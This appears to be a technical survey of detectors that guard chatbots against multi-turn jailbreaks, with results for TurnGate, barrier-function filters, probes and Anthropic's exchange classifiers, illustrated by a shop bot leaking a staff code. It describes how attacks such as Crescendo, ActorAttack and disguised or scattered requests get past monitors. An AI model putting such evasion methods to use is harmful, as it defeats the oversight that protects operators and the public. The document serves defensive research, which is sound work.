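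An early alarm can be useful. Some monitors flagged the user's message just before the agent agreed to it, which is when a shop would want to hold back the reply. But many early alarms came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Of 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected, one followed a conversation with no harmful content. In the kettle chat, an alarm when the user asks which discounts exist would stop an attacker early but also annoy many honest customers.

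Leaving out the bot's replies shortens the input but removes information. In the kettle chat, the customer asks about "the last one on the list" and later wants a code filled in, but she never says what the last item is. If it were the newsletter voucher, which the shop gives to anyone, her requests would be harmless. A monitor that reads only requests also can't tell whether the bot granted them.

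A monitor that reads the replies can still have this problem. When the agent refused a harmful request, the monitor that judged the tasks together still rated the refusal as highly suspicious. Its ratings were between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with every language model used to run it, except one small model that gave 6.9. The choice of what to judge mattered even more when the hostile instruction came from a tool result, like the planted product review in an earlier example. In those cases, the same monitor had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while the monitor that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985.

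The monitor needs more computation as the conversation grows because it rereads the old text at every check. If a conversation has 24 alternating turns of 256 tokens and the monitor checks it after each user message, it reads 1 + 3 + … + 23 = 144 turns, or 36,864 tokens. Reading the whole conversation once would take 6,144. Checking only the user messages would take 19,968 tokens, and fewer in practice because customers usually write less than bots. Software that stores the model's intermediate results can avoid much of the repeated work. A small model may also be good enough, since both whole-conversation monitors kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on split tasks with a model of only 2 billion parameters.

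A detector that combines evidence from several requests also needs those requests to be in one record. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who split a task across accounts that the service can't connect, so each record contains only part of the task.

### A memory of fixed size

Some detectors avoid re-reading by carrying a compressed memory from turn to turn. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, convert each user message into a vector eₜ and use it to update a memory hₜ:

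hₜ = RNN(hₜ₋₁, eₜ).

A recurrent neural network (RNN) feeds its previous state into the next step. Training determines what it keeps in that state and what it discards. The final classifier receives both the state and the latest message, so that a long harmless history doesn't mask one openly hostile message. The work per message stays constant however long the conversation gets, and each check took less than 20 milliseconds on a T4, an older data-centre GPU.

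The detector, whose developers work for the security company Highflame, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.84 on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. Two existing guard models scored 0.67. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise conversation length, a problem that Mishra and colleagues described.

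### A learned safe region

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) applies an idea from control engineering. A robot's controller may define a safe region and block any movement that would make it impossible for the robot to stay inside. Similarly, the paper's system treats the conversation as a point that moves with every user message, and it filters out messages predicted to lead to an unsafe reply.

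Let uₖ be the vector for the user's k-th message and xₖ the state after it. A learned function f moves the state, and another, g, predicts the vector zₖ of the bot's reply:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), zₖ ≈ g(xₖ, uₖ), with x₀ = 0.

Training f and g to predict replies forces the state to retain whatever in the earlier messages influences the next answer. A third network, h, predicts how a judge would rate the coming reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe. Its output is

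h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = P(unsafe) − P(most likely safe rating).

The system blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0, where η is a safety margin the operator chooses. A larger margin shrinks the region in which messages may pass.

The neural barrier function is the worst case of this test over all plausible next messages:

φ(x) = max over u of h(x, u) + η.

If φ(x) is negative, no plausible next message should produce an unsafe reply. Hu, Robey and Liu prove that the conversation stays safe if φ(x) is negative now and would remain negative after any plausible next message, assuming that the learned functions describe the conversation correctly. In use, the system applies h only to the message the customer has sent, without searching over other possible messages. It is therefore better described as a trained classifier that takes earlier messages into account than as a guarantee of safety.

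During training, the researchers also penalised states from which the next message in a recorded attack would come too close to the unsafe region. They left out the last three turns of each attack because a safe outcome might no longer be possible by then. The training conversations were attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo. The filter has only about 115 million parameters, including the network that turns text into vectors.

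The margin strongly affected both attacks and ordinary use. These are the results for GPT-4o, with success measured per harmful objective. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and MTBench rates the quality of two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Filter | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | MMLU score | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 56.5% | 87.0% | 9.35 |
| η = 0 | 21.0% | 48.5% | 85.1% | 9.23 |
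| η = 0.0001 | 19.0% | 48.0% | 84.1% | 9.19 |
| η = 0.001 | 3.5% | 26.0% | 62.7% | 8.77 |

The setting that roughly halved Crescendo's success also blocked about 28% of the exam questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Hu, Robey and Liu say this happened because the general-knowledge questions were unlike the training data and came without context. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose only from 0.4% to 2.6%, so an operator who tested only those questions would have missed the problem. The researchers recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise.

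With η = 0.001, the filter also reduced Crescendo's success rate on newer models, from 35.0% to 15.0% on GPT-5 but only from 37.0% to 30.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Miah and colleagues found similarly uneven results in an outside test of the filter on Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 harmful objectives and seven attack methods. The filter cut the attacks' average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. ActorAttack's rate fell from 45.0% to 7.5%, but the rate for X-Teaming, which plans and revises its approach automatically, fell only from 90.8% to 85.8%. Miah and colleagues were comparing the filter with their own defence, and the filter's performance depends on the margin, but the differences between attack methods are too large to dismiss for those reasons.

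Hu, Robey and Liu also tried an adaptive attacker, which raised the success rate against the filter only from 43.0% to 43.5%. The small increase is weak evidence of robustness because the attacker sampled three versions of each message and chose the one the filter rated most dangerous, when someone trying to get past the filter would choose the one it rated safest.

### Choosing between them

We can't rank these approaches by their published scores, because each score comes from a different set of attacks and harmless conversations. Their designs are easier to compare.

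| Approach | What it sees | Cost and delay per message | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined message scores | One number per message | One small calculation after the existing filter | Misses escalation in mild language |
| Hierarchical detector | Latest 24 turns from both sides | Encodes one new turn if earlier ones are stored, then compares turns | Misses evidence outside its limits |
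| Language model reading requests | All user messages, without the bot's replies | A model call whose input keeps growing | Raises alarms on preparation, can't tell what the bot revealed |
| Recurrent detector | Latest user message and a fixed-size memory | Constant work, under 20 ms in one test | May lose an early detail |
| Neural barrier function | Latest user message and a predicted state | Constant work by small networks | Blocks unfamiliar harmless questions, misses some attack styles |

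The last two detectors update their memory only from the user's messages, so neither receives the bot's actual replies. The barrier function's state reflects how a bot would probably answer, based on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. If the shop's bot unexpectedly lists a staff discount, that reply doesn't change the state.

More history can also add noise. The gradient-based detector that Sheta and Masoudi tested did better with short windows than with the full history, so chatbot operators should test several window lengths.

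A monitor's delay matters only if it makes the customer wait. A monitor that needs just the customer's messages can run while the bot is writing its reply, and the shop can hold the finished reply until the score arrives. A slower language model could check only the chats that a faster detector flags, but as in intent classification, it would never see the attacks that the first detector missed.

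The shop's greatest difficulty may be that none of the trained detectors has learned its policy. Those detectors were trained on conversations about generally harmful subjects, not polite requests for discount codes. A language-model monitor can receive the shop's rules as text and apply them the same day, though it may apply them badly. A trained detector would need examples of customers obtaining staff codes and oversized refunds, along with similar chats from honest customers. The shop can get its first examples of both from its own attack tests and the harmless counterparts written for them.

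## Detectors that check the reply before it is sent

At the end of the kettle chat, the bot might write the staff code into the discount email or explain that only employees can use that discount. Only the first reply breaks the shop's policy, but a detector that reads just the customer's messages can't tell which reply the bot gave.

The shop can avoid this by holding each reply until a detector has judged it together with the preceding conversation. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, May 2026), a paper in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for this approach on harmful subjects generally. Whether a series of questions is dangerous can depend on whether the bot answers in general terms or supplies the missing detail.

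A bot with tools needs the same check on its actions before they run. If the payment software sends a $400 refund before the detector reads the reply announcing it, blocking the reply only hides the refund from the customer.

### The closure turn

Shen and colleagues count a user's message and the reply to it as one turn. Before the user receives the reply at turn t, the detector has

xₜ = (q₁, r₁, …, qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, qₜ, r̃ₜ),

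where each q is a message from the user, each r is a reply the user has received, and r̃ₜ is the draft that the detector is holding. For a harmful aim g, Suff(xₜ, g) equals 1 if the information in xₜ would be enough for a capable person to carry out g, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is the first turn at which it equals 1:

t* = min{ t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 },

with t* = ∞ if that never happens.

In the kettle chat, the customer is trying to get the staff code. If the bot's sixth draft contains the code, t* = 6. If the bot had put the code in the email it drafted one turn earlier, t* would be 5, although the customer's messages up to then would be the same. If the bot refuses and she gives up, there is no closure turn and t* = ∞, as for an honest customer. The closure turn therefore depends on what the user obtains.

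### Five possible outcomes

Let η be the turn at which the detector first blocks a reply, with η = ∞ if it never does. In Shen and colleagues' model, a block ends the conversation. A harmless conversation can run to its end or be stopped by a false alarm, a harmful one can end too early, on time or too late, and each of these outcomes has a value.

| Conversation | What the detector does | In symbols | Value |
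|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never blocks | t* = ∞, η = ∞ | +u_ben |
| Harmless | Blocks at some turn | t* = ∞, η < ∞ | −c_fp |
| Harmful | Blocks at the closure turn | η = t* | +u_hit |
| Harmful | Blocks too early | η < t* | −c_early (1 − φ) |
| Harmful | Blocks too late or never | η > t* | −c_miss |

The best detector has the highest average value over all conversations. A detector that blocks early gets partial credit, φ, between 0 and 1. Shen and colleagues tried three versions of φ: 0, η/t*, and (η/t*)², where η is the turn at which the detector blocks and t* is the closure turn. If the detector blocks at turn 3 and the closure turn is 6, these give 0, 0.5 and 0.25.

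The penalty for blocking early protects honest customers, who may begin with the same questions as an attacker. A late block carries the same penalty as a complete miss, because the user already has the information. A shop might prefer a smaller penalty for a late block, since the block reveals the leak and the shop can then cancel a leaked staff code.

### Training TurnGate

Shen and colleagues trained a detector called TurnGate for this problem. Most safety datasets label single messages or whole conversations, so the researchers first built one that marks closure turns. They took 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests from an existing collection, half about chemistry and half about cybersecurity. The harmless requests are hard negatives because they share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones.

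An automated attacker pursued each harmful aim in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, choosing each question based on the last reply and going back to an earlier point when it got stuck. After each reply, a language model judged whether the attacker had enough to achieve the aim. If so, the conversation ended and the researchers recorded that turn as t*. The same program pursued each harmless request until it had a full answer, and the researchers recorded t* = ∞ for those conversations. The resulting Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) has 20 conversations per request, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

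TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives the conversation and the draft reply, and outputs 0 to block the reply or 1 to pass it.

In the first, supervised stage of training, the researchers split every conversation into one example per turn, with "block" as the right answer at the closure turn and "pass" at every other turn. Because "pass" is right so often, a model can do well on these examples by hardly ever blocking. The researchers therefore weighted each example by the size of the reward or penalty at stake.

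The second stage was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its decisions earn more reward. The rewards follow the table of outcomes, except that the model also earns u_ben for every turn it correctly passes before the closure turn. A decision to pass can lead to a timely block or a miss several turns later, so the method also credits each decision with part of what follows:

Aₜ = Rₜ + γλAₜ₊₁.

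Here Rₜ is the reward at turn t, rescaled for comparison with similar conversations, and γλ reduces the influence of later turns. Training makes decisions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version. All training used recorded conversations, so no attacker responded to TurnGate's blocks.

### Results on recorded conversations

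Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate and other detectors on conversations from requests they had left out of training.

| Detector | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful: blocked at closure turn | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate after supervised training only | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same model, supervised without weights | 93.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% |
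| Same model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user requests only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, conversation and draft reply | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, conversation and draft reply | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of attacks in time, but in half of those cases it blocked too early. Judging by the partial-credit scores, the average early block came about 46% of the way to the closure turn. Reinforcement learning cut the miss rate by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points became early blocks rather than blocks at the closure turn.

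The version trained on whole-conversation labels missed fewer attacks than TurnGate but blocked 39% of the harmless conversations. Its labels didn't mark the turn at which a conversation becomes harmful, so it tended to block at the first suspicious turn. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, let nearly everything through.

The table is weaker evidence for reading the reply than it first appears. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks with the draft reply than with the requests alone, although it also blocked fewer harmless conversations. Its instructions also differed, since it was asked whether the exchange produced harmful content when it had the reply, and whether the requests together served a malicious purpose when it didn't. A detector that reads the reply can evidently still do badly if it is given the wrong question. Measuring the benefit of the reply itself would require a second TurnGate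 trained without it, which the comparison doesn't include.

The 17.7% miss rate is also uncertain because the test set's roughly 1,200 harmful conversations come from only 60 requests, and conversations with the same aim probably resemble one another. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if all the conversations were independent and about 10 if only the requests were.

### Attackers who adapt and subjects the detector has not seen

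In a live test, the automated attacker could respond to TurnGate's blocks by going back and trying another route, much as a customer might edit a message or open a new chat. It achieved 26% of its aims with five rounds of probing, the smallest budget, and just under 68% with 25 rounds, the largest. Against the best competing detector, it achieved about 77% with 25 rounds. TurnGate slowed this attacker down, but an operator who allows unlimited retries would lose much of the benefit.

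Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on one subject and tested it on the other.

| Tested on | Trained on | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 92.9% | 20.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 86.3% | 50.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 97.4% | 11.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 73.9% | 41.2% |

The miss rate more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other, and false alarms also rose, though Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate. Both specialised versions let through more harmless conversations than the version trained on both subjects. This may be partly chance, since each result comes from one training run, but it suggests that a detector for one narrow policy could be easier to train than a general one.

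TurnGate did better in tests on other collections of harmful requests, reducing the attacker's success in 10 of 12 categories. It made no difference for economic harm, perhaps the category most relevant to a shop.

### Who decides what is sufficient

All of these results depend on what an automated judge classifies as "sufficient" information. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn can vary with the choice of judge and with what the attacker already knows. For example, someone who has seen last year's staff codes needs less information from the bot than someone who hasn't.

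The judge's printed instructions include the harmful aim and the assistant's response but not the earlier conversation, so the original labels may depend more on the last reply than they should under the definition. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the labels by assessing whether the conversation was sufficient at the closure turn and still insufficient one turn before. This probably removed many errors, but it compared one language model's judgments with another's instead of with those of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the live attacks, so any error in how it assesses sufficiency could affect both the labels and the live results.

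Simple software can check whether a reply breaks the shop's firmest rules, but vaguer harms are still hard to judge, such as a checklist that teaches people to claim refunds for goods that were never broken. The shop would have to write down how much detail is too much before anyone could label a closure turn.

*SpecGuard* (2026) raises a related objection, that TurnGate and similar detectors make decisions without an explicit definition of a violation. It proposes rules about the order of events in a conversation, written so that software can check them. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) objects to reducing a whole conversation to one score and adds a separate check on the finished reply. It criticizes *THRD* (2026), among others, which needs no training and rates the latest message, the history and the reply separately before combining the ratings. The separate ratings would at least let a shop's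 reviewer see which part of a conversation caused the alarm.

### Anthropic's exchange classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried a related design on real traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples that the company generates from written rules about what is allowed. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model disguise its answer, so that neither classifier alone had enough context to recognise the harm.

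*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation before it. Suppose a customer guesses a staff code and asks a shop's chatbot whether it is right. An output filter that checks only the reply finds nothing suspicious in "Yes, that's correct", but an exchange classifier also checks the question, so it can detect that the reply confirms the code.

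The exchange classifier first checks the user's message, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens while the model is still writing. It stores its intermediate results so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. TurnGate waits for the complete draft. Checking during generation lets the customer start reading immediately, but she will already have seen anything that appeared before the alarm. That may be acceptable for a long set of instructions, where the first sentence is of little use alone. It works poorly for an eight-character staff code, so the shop should hold the full reply in that case.

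The two systems also used different training labels. Anthropic's labels mark an exchange as harmful or harmless but do not identify a closure turn. Anthropic mainly tested its system against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most forbidden questions in a subject, rather than attacks that build slowly over many turns.

### How much two failures can establish

Anthropic offered outside testers bounties for a method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The maximum bounty was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk failure if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted only if it scored at least half as well as one from an unguarded model.

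Testers found 13 high-risk failures in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, from 1.9 to 0.9 per 100,000 attempts, but this could easily be chance. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the attempts, so if the two designs were equally easy to break, it would have about 3 or 4 of the 15 failures on average, and 2 or fewer about 25% of the time.

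The two designs also guarded different Claude models, which complicates the comparison. A single tester may send thousands of similar attempts, so the number of attempts overstates the amount of independent testing. The time testers needed supports the same conclusion as the failure rate, but with even less evidence. Testers found four methods that got answers to all eight questions under the older design, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own estimates. They found one that did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

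### Screening in two stages

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper exchange classifier in front of a newer, more accurate one. The cheaper classifier checks every exchange and escalates about 10% to the second. It costs about a third as much per exchange as the second, so running both costs about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of what running the second on all traffic would. Newer models and more efficient software cut the total to less than a fifth of the original exchange classifier's cost.

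When a detector that uses less computing power runs first, the usual weakness is that the attacks it misses never reach the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues limited this problem by setting the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. The low threshold was practical because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal.

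Testers found 5 high-risk failures in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of these methods got the model to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

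The final design replaced the cheap first classifier with a linear probe. A probe doesn't process the text separately. It uses the activations of the guarded model, the numbers that the model's layers compute anyway for each token. Let ψₜ be the activations from all layers at token t, joined into one long vector. The probe computes a raw score and turns it into a probability of harm:

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b,

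pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

Training sets the weights W and the offset b. The calculation is the same kind as in the last layer of an intent classifier, but it produces a harmful-or-harmless decision at every token.

A score for every token makes false alarms likely, because a single odd word can produce a spike. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

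z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The 8 alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives about 4%. In use, the probe takes a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The training labels cause a further difficulty. A label covers a whole exchange, but many harmful replies begin harmlessly. Two replies might both open with "The staff discount works at the checkout", and only one of them then gives the code. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

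wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ),

where the sum covers the tokens in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can give the shared opening a low score without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless reply gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm stops the rest of the reply.

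Probes need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from attack tests, their probe for Claude Sonnet 4 performed nearly as well as a classifier that needs much more computation, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

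The probe and the separate classifier did better together than either did alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same data they used to test it, but equal weights did almost as well.

A shop that rents its model through a programming interface usually can't build a probe because it has no access to the model's activations. It would need an open-weight model or a provider that offers probes. Even then, the probes may fail on long conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a more recent probe, built for one model and a fixed policy.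 It leaves open whether such probes transfer to other deployed systems, and whether users could one day describe in words the behaviour to detect, so that a shop wouldn't have to train a new probe whenever its discount policy changed.

### The complete system and later results

In the complete system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final raw score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows.

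| Design | High-risk failures | Attempts | Cost relative to older design | Production traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The complete system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run its Claude Opus 4 model. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk failure and no universal jailbreak. One failure is again too few to rank the design against the others. But the three designs that read both sides of the conversation had 8 failures in total in 993,000 attempts. If they were no safer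 than the older design, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour less than one time in twenty. This is reasonable evidence for reading both sides, though the questions and bounties changed between tests.

The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran in shadow mode, recording what it would have blocked but not blocking it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its first published classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the redesign. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many flags were mistaken, and enforcing a shop's discount policy would produce a different rate.

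*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported that a well-resourced automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful test prompts, depending on the model. The low failure rates against bounty hunters are therefore poor evidence of how often detectors fail against attackers with that much automation.

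Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company thought the model's new guardrails were strong enough to keep its dangerous skills from the wrong people. A reported jailbreak soon led to US export controls. Willison noted that Anthropic classified the jailbreak as potentially narrow rather than universal. The company trained another classifier, and Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

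Cautious safeguards also hindered honest users. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards blocked some tasks that were unlikely to be dangerous, and that the reported technique had given access only to routine defensive security work. For biology, Anthropic started with a broad classifier so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to refine the classifier afterwards. A shop could likewise have its detector hold every reply about staff discounts at first, then narrow the rule as it collects harmless examples.

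One of the largest known failures came from a configuration setting and required no clever input. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging for about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 contractors. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that infrastructure bugs can be as effective as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the whole system. The shop can do this by regularly asking its test copy, set up exactly like the real bot, for the invented staff code and checking that the system blocks the reply and logs the attempt.

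## Setting the alarm threshold on real traffic

Every detector that produces a score needs a threshold, and the shop can't simply copy a published one. Attacks are much more common in test sets than in the shop's real traffic, and the harmless conversations in a test set may be very different from the shop's own.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a bot has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are attacks. Hu and colleagues trained a detector to compare turns with one another. In their test, it had 92.1% recall and a 2.8% false-positive rate. At those rates, it would catch 921 attacks and raise about 27,970 false alarms on the other 999,000 conversations. Only about 3% of its alarms would be for real attacks. If staff took two minutes to read each flagged conversation, they would need about 960 hours to find the 921 attacks.

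If b is the share of conversations that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

This table keeps recall at 92.1% and varies the other two quantities.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Precision with 2.8% false positives | Precision with 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 41.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 24.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 64.8% |
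| 0.01% | 0.3% | 15.6% |

The first row has the same share of attacks as Hu and colleagues' test set, and that share explains their published precision of 95.9%. When attacks are rare, better recall hardly improves precision. At one attack per thousand conversations, perfect recall would raise precision only from 3.2% to 3.5%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 6.2%. The last column is optimistic because raising the threshold enough to halve the false-positive rate would also lower recall.

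The complete system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged about 0.05% of production traffic, so a rate that low is possible in some settings. But they counted single requests, and the share of whole conversations with a flag could be higher. Their system also looks for requests for help with weapons, which few people make. The shop's detector has to find attacks among questions about discounts and refunds, which its customers ask constantly.

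The shop can't work out its attack rate by counting alarms, because nearly all of them are false. In the example, the detector flags 2.89% of conversations. If the shop believed the false-positive rate was 2.7% when it was actually 2.8%, it would estimate about twice as many attacks as there were. Reading a random sample of the alarms is more reliable. If 13 out of 400 are real attacks, precision is about 3%.

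### A threshold that failed on real chats

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless conversations the detector receives. Sheta and colleagues measured this with GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a message with the beginning of a compliant reply, "Sure", and computes a gradient, which here describes how small changes to the model's weights would affect the likelihood of that reply. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of weights. GradSafe stores their average direction, g, and scores a new message x by how closely its own gradient matches:

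S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g),

where L measures how unlikely the model finds the reply. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

To apply this to conversations, the researchers slid a window over the user's messages, leaving out the bot's replies. With a window of three, GradSafe scores the latest three messages together after each new one. The conversation's score is the highest score of any window. In the kettle chat, the last window would contain messages 4 to 6. With a window of one, GradSafe scores each message alone.

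The attacks were the 537 human-written conversations in the MHJ collection. The researchers compared them with two sets of harmless chats. One contained 183 conversations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about subjects like cooking and travel. The other contained 2,000 real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection, chosen to match the attacks in length.

They summarised the results with AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. With a window of three, AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic chats and 0.76 against the real ones. The threshold chosen on synthetic data flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats but 90.9% of the real ones, so a chatbot using it would have turned away nearly all its honest users.

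Realism may not explain the whole difference. The synthetic chats were mostly two turns long, while the attacks were longer and so had more windows that could score high. The threshold was also the one that gave the best F1 score on a set in which three-quarters of the conversations were attacks, which puts little weight on false alarms. And some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. The threshold is still unusable, but a team that chose its threshold differently might see a smaller difference.

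On the WildChat data, shorter windows did better.

| Messages scored together | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 42.3% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 40.0% |
| All user messages | 0.74 | 32.0% |

Even the best setting would be impractical for the bot with a million conversations. That setting would catch 508 attacks and raise 99,900 false alarms, so about one alarm in 200 would be real.

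Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal by adding gradients that point in other directions. In long conversations (at least seven user messages), AUROC was also higher for single messages than for the full history, at 0.86 versus 0.74.

The method did poorly in two further tests. Against automated Crescendo attacks, scoring single messages did no better than chance, and with windows of three messages AUROC fell to 0.31, so the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats. The attacker's questions were neutral and formal, and the unsafe content appeared in replies that the detector never received. The researchers then repeated the test with the human-written attacks on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and computed a new unsafe direction for it. No setting exceeded an AUROC of 0.59, and this time scoring the full history worked best, so dilution can't be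 a general explanation.

### Whether other detectors have the same problem

Other detectors share GradSafe's difficulty with thresholds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe, three other detectors that use a model's internal activity, and a filter that looks for improbable text, using single prompts and four older open models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, based on 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions. On real prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%. On ToxicChat, which also contains real prompts, GradSafe flagged between 7.8% and 30.4%, depending on the model. Because the thresholds were set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher.

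Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it also lowered detection. For one model, the average share of attacks that GradSafe detected fell from 74.4% to 41.0%. The higher rate had come partly from flagging too many prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, no internal-activity detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962. Small changes in the threshold can also matter a lot. In one case, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection of one type of attack from 11.4% to 100%. A shop that deploys a chatbot therefore needs to know how much of each type of attack the detector catches at the threshold it will actually use.

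These results are much weaker evidence about detectors trained on whole conversations. GradSafe took its stored direction from single prompts and had no training on dialogue. Hu and colleagues used real chats from WildChat and other collections for both training and testing, so their 2.8% partly reflects how real people write, though it may still be wrong for a shop's chatbot.

Training on synthetic conversations can work. Mishra and colleagues trained a small network only on synthetic data, then tested it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 real harmless chats of the same length. It reached an AUROC of 0.919. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 on the same test data, though it had scored close to 1.0 on synthetic conversations.

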